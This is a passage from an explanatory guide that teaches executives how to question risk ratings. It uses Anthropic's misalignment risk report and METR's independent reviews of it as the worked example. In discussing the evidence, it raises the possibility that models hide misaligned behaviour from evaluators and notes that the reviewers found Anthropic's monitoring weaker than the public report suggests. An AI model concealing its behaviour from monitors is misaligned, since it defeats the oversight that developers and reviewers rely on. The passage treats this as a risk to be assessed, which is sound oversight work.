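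The claims depend on each other more than they appear to. Much of the reassurance comes from not having observed certain behaviour, which means little if models can hide it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. A shared assumption like this raises the chance that safeguards fail together. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Adding a 5% chance that a single mistaken assumption defeats all of them raises that figure to about 5.1%.

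#### Agreement for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

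The most useful part of METR's review for an executive is its reason for agreeing with the "low" rating, because that reason determines how long the rating will last. The rating may survive the arrival of a more capable model if the risk is low because safeguards work, but each more capable model puts it in doubt if the risk is low because models aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has released several models since July, including Mythos 5.2.

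The doubt about Anthropic's methods is just as important. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true risk is high, and an assessment would return "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low. If it would also return "low" 80% of the time when the risk was high, then a "low" rating reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 17%. If it would miss a high risk only 10% of the time, the same rating reduces the chance to about 3%. (These figures are invented and are not estimates of Anthropic's risk.)

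#### What the withheld evidence changed

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. They still agreed with the "low" rating, but someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in one of the safeguards supporting that rating.

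Anthropic had also not yet examined the records of the AISI test when it made its own assessment, although they bear directly on the harm from known misalignment (claim 2). It published its analysis of that test on 23 October, three days after METR's review.

Two further METR documents, from November, examine how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning should come before the danger. A board told only that the risk was low might not ask about the threshold.

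METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other organisations could do something similar when a security team can't describe an unrepaired weakness to the whole board. The team can still disclose that the weakness exists and who has examined it.

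#### An earlier disagreement over the evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR (2026) agreed with the rating but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR's confidence came partly from its own later tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and from the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

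The February report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants and that its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". An error like this can noticeably change the result of a small survey, though it would hardly matter in a survey of thousands. If a summary omits the number of participants, readers can't tell how much such an error could matter.

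#### How independent was the review?

METR's agreement is weaker evidence if METR depends on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. METR has disclosed the social ties. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

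Ties like these would be more likely to make METR too lenient than too harsh, so an executive should give more weight to its criticisms of the evidence than to its agreement with the rating.

A three-sentence summary would be more useful to executives than the word "low" alone: "We judge the risk from the models we had on 15 July to be low, mainly because their capabilities are limited. Outside reviewers doubt that our methods would detect a higher risk, and they consider our monitoring weaker than our public report suggests. We will reassess before using a more capable model."

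### Questions to ask about any number

An executive doesn't need technical training to ask the following questions, and a team that has done the work should be able to answer them quickly.

- **What would we do differently if this number were twice as bad?** If the answer is "nothing", the number can come off the page.
- **Out of how many, and who is missing?** "One wrong address" could be one of 300 claimants reached by phone or one of 5,000 changes.
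- **How far could chance have moved it?** The apparent fall in correct advice from 96.2% to 95.5% is well within the range of chance.
- **Did the test or the effort change since last time?** Fewer findings after three days of testing than after ten are no sign of improvement.
- **If the system were unsafe, would this number look any different?** METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods come down to this.
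- **Who benefits if it improves, and do they control the measurement?** A security manager with a bonus at stake shouldn't set the length of the test.
- **What have you seen that I haven't, and does it point the same way?** Confidential details may have to stay confidential, but the answer to this question usually doesn't.
- **What would make this result out of date?** For the "low" rating, a more capable model would be enough.
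- **Who has to act at the threshold, and can they do it tonight?** If the only person who can switch off the address tool is on holiday, the threshold won't protect anyone.
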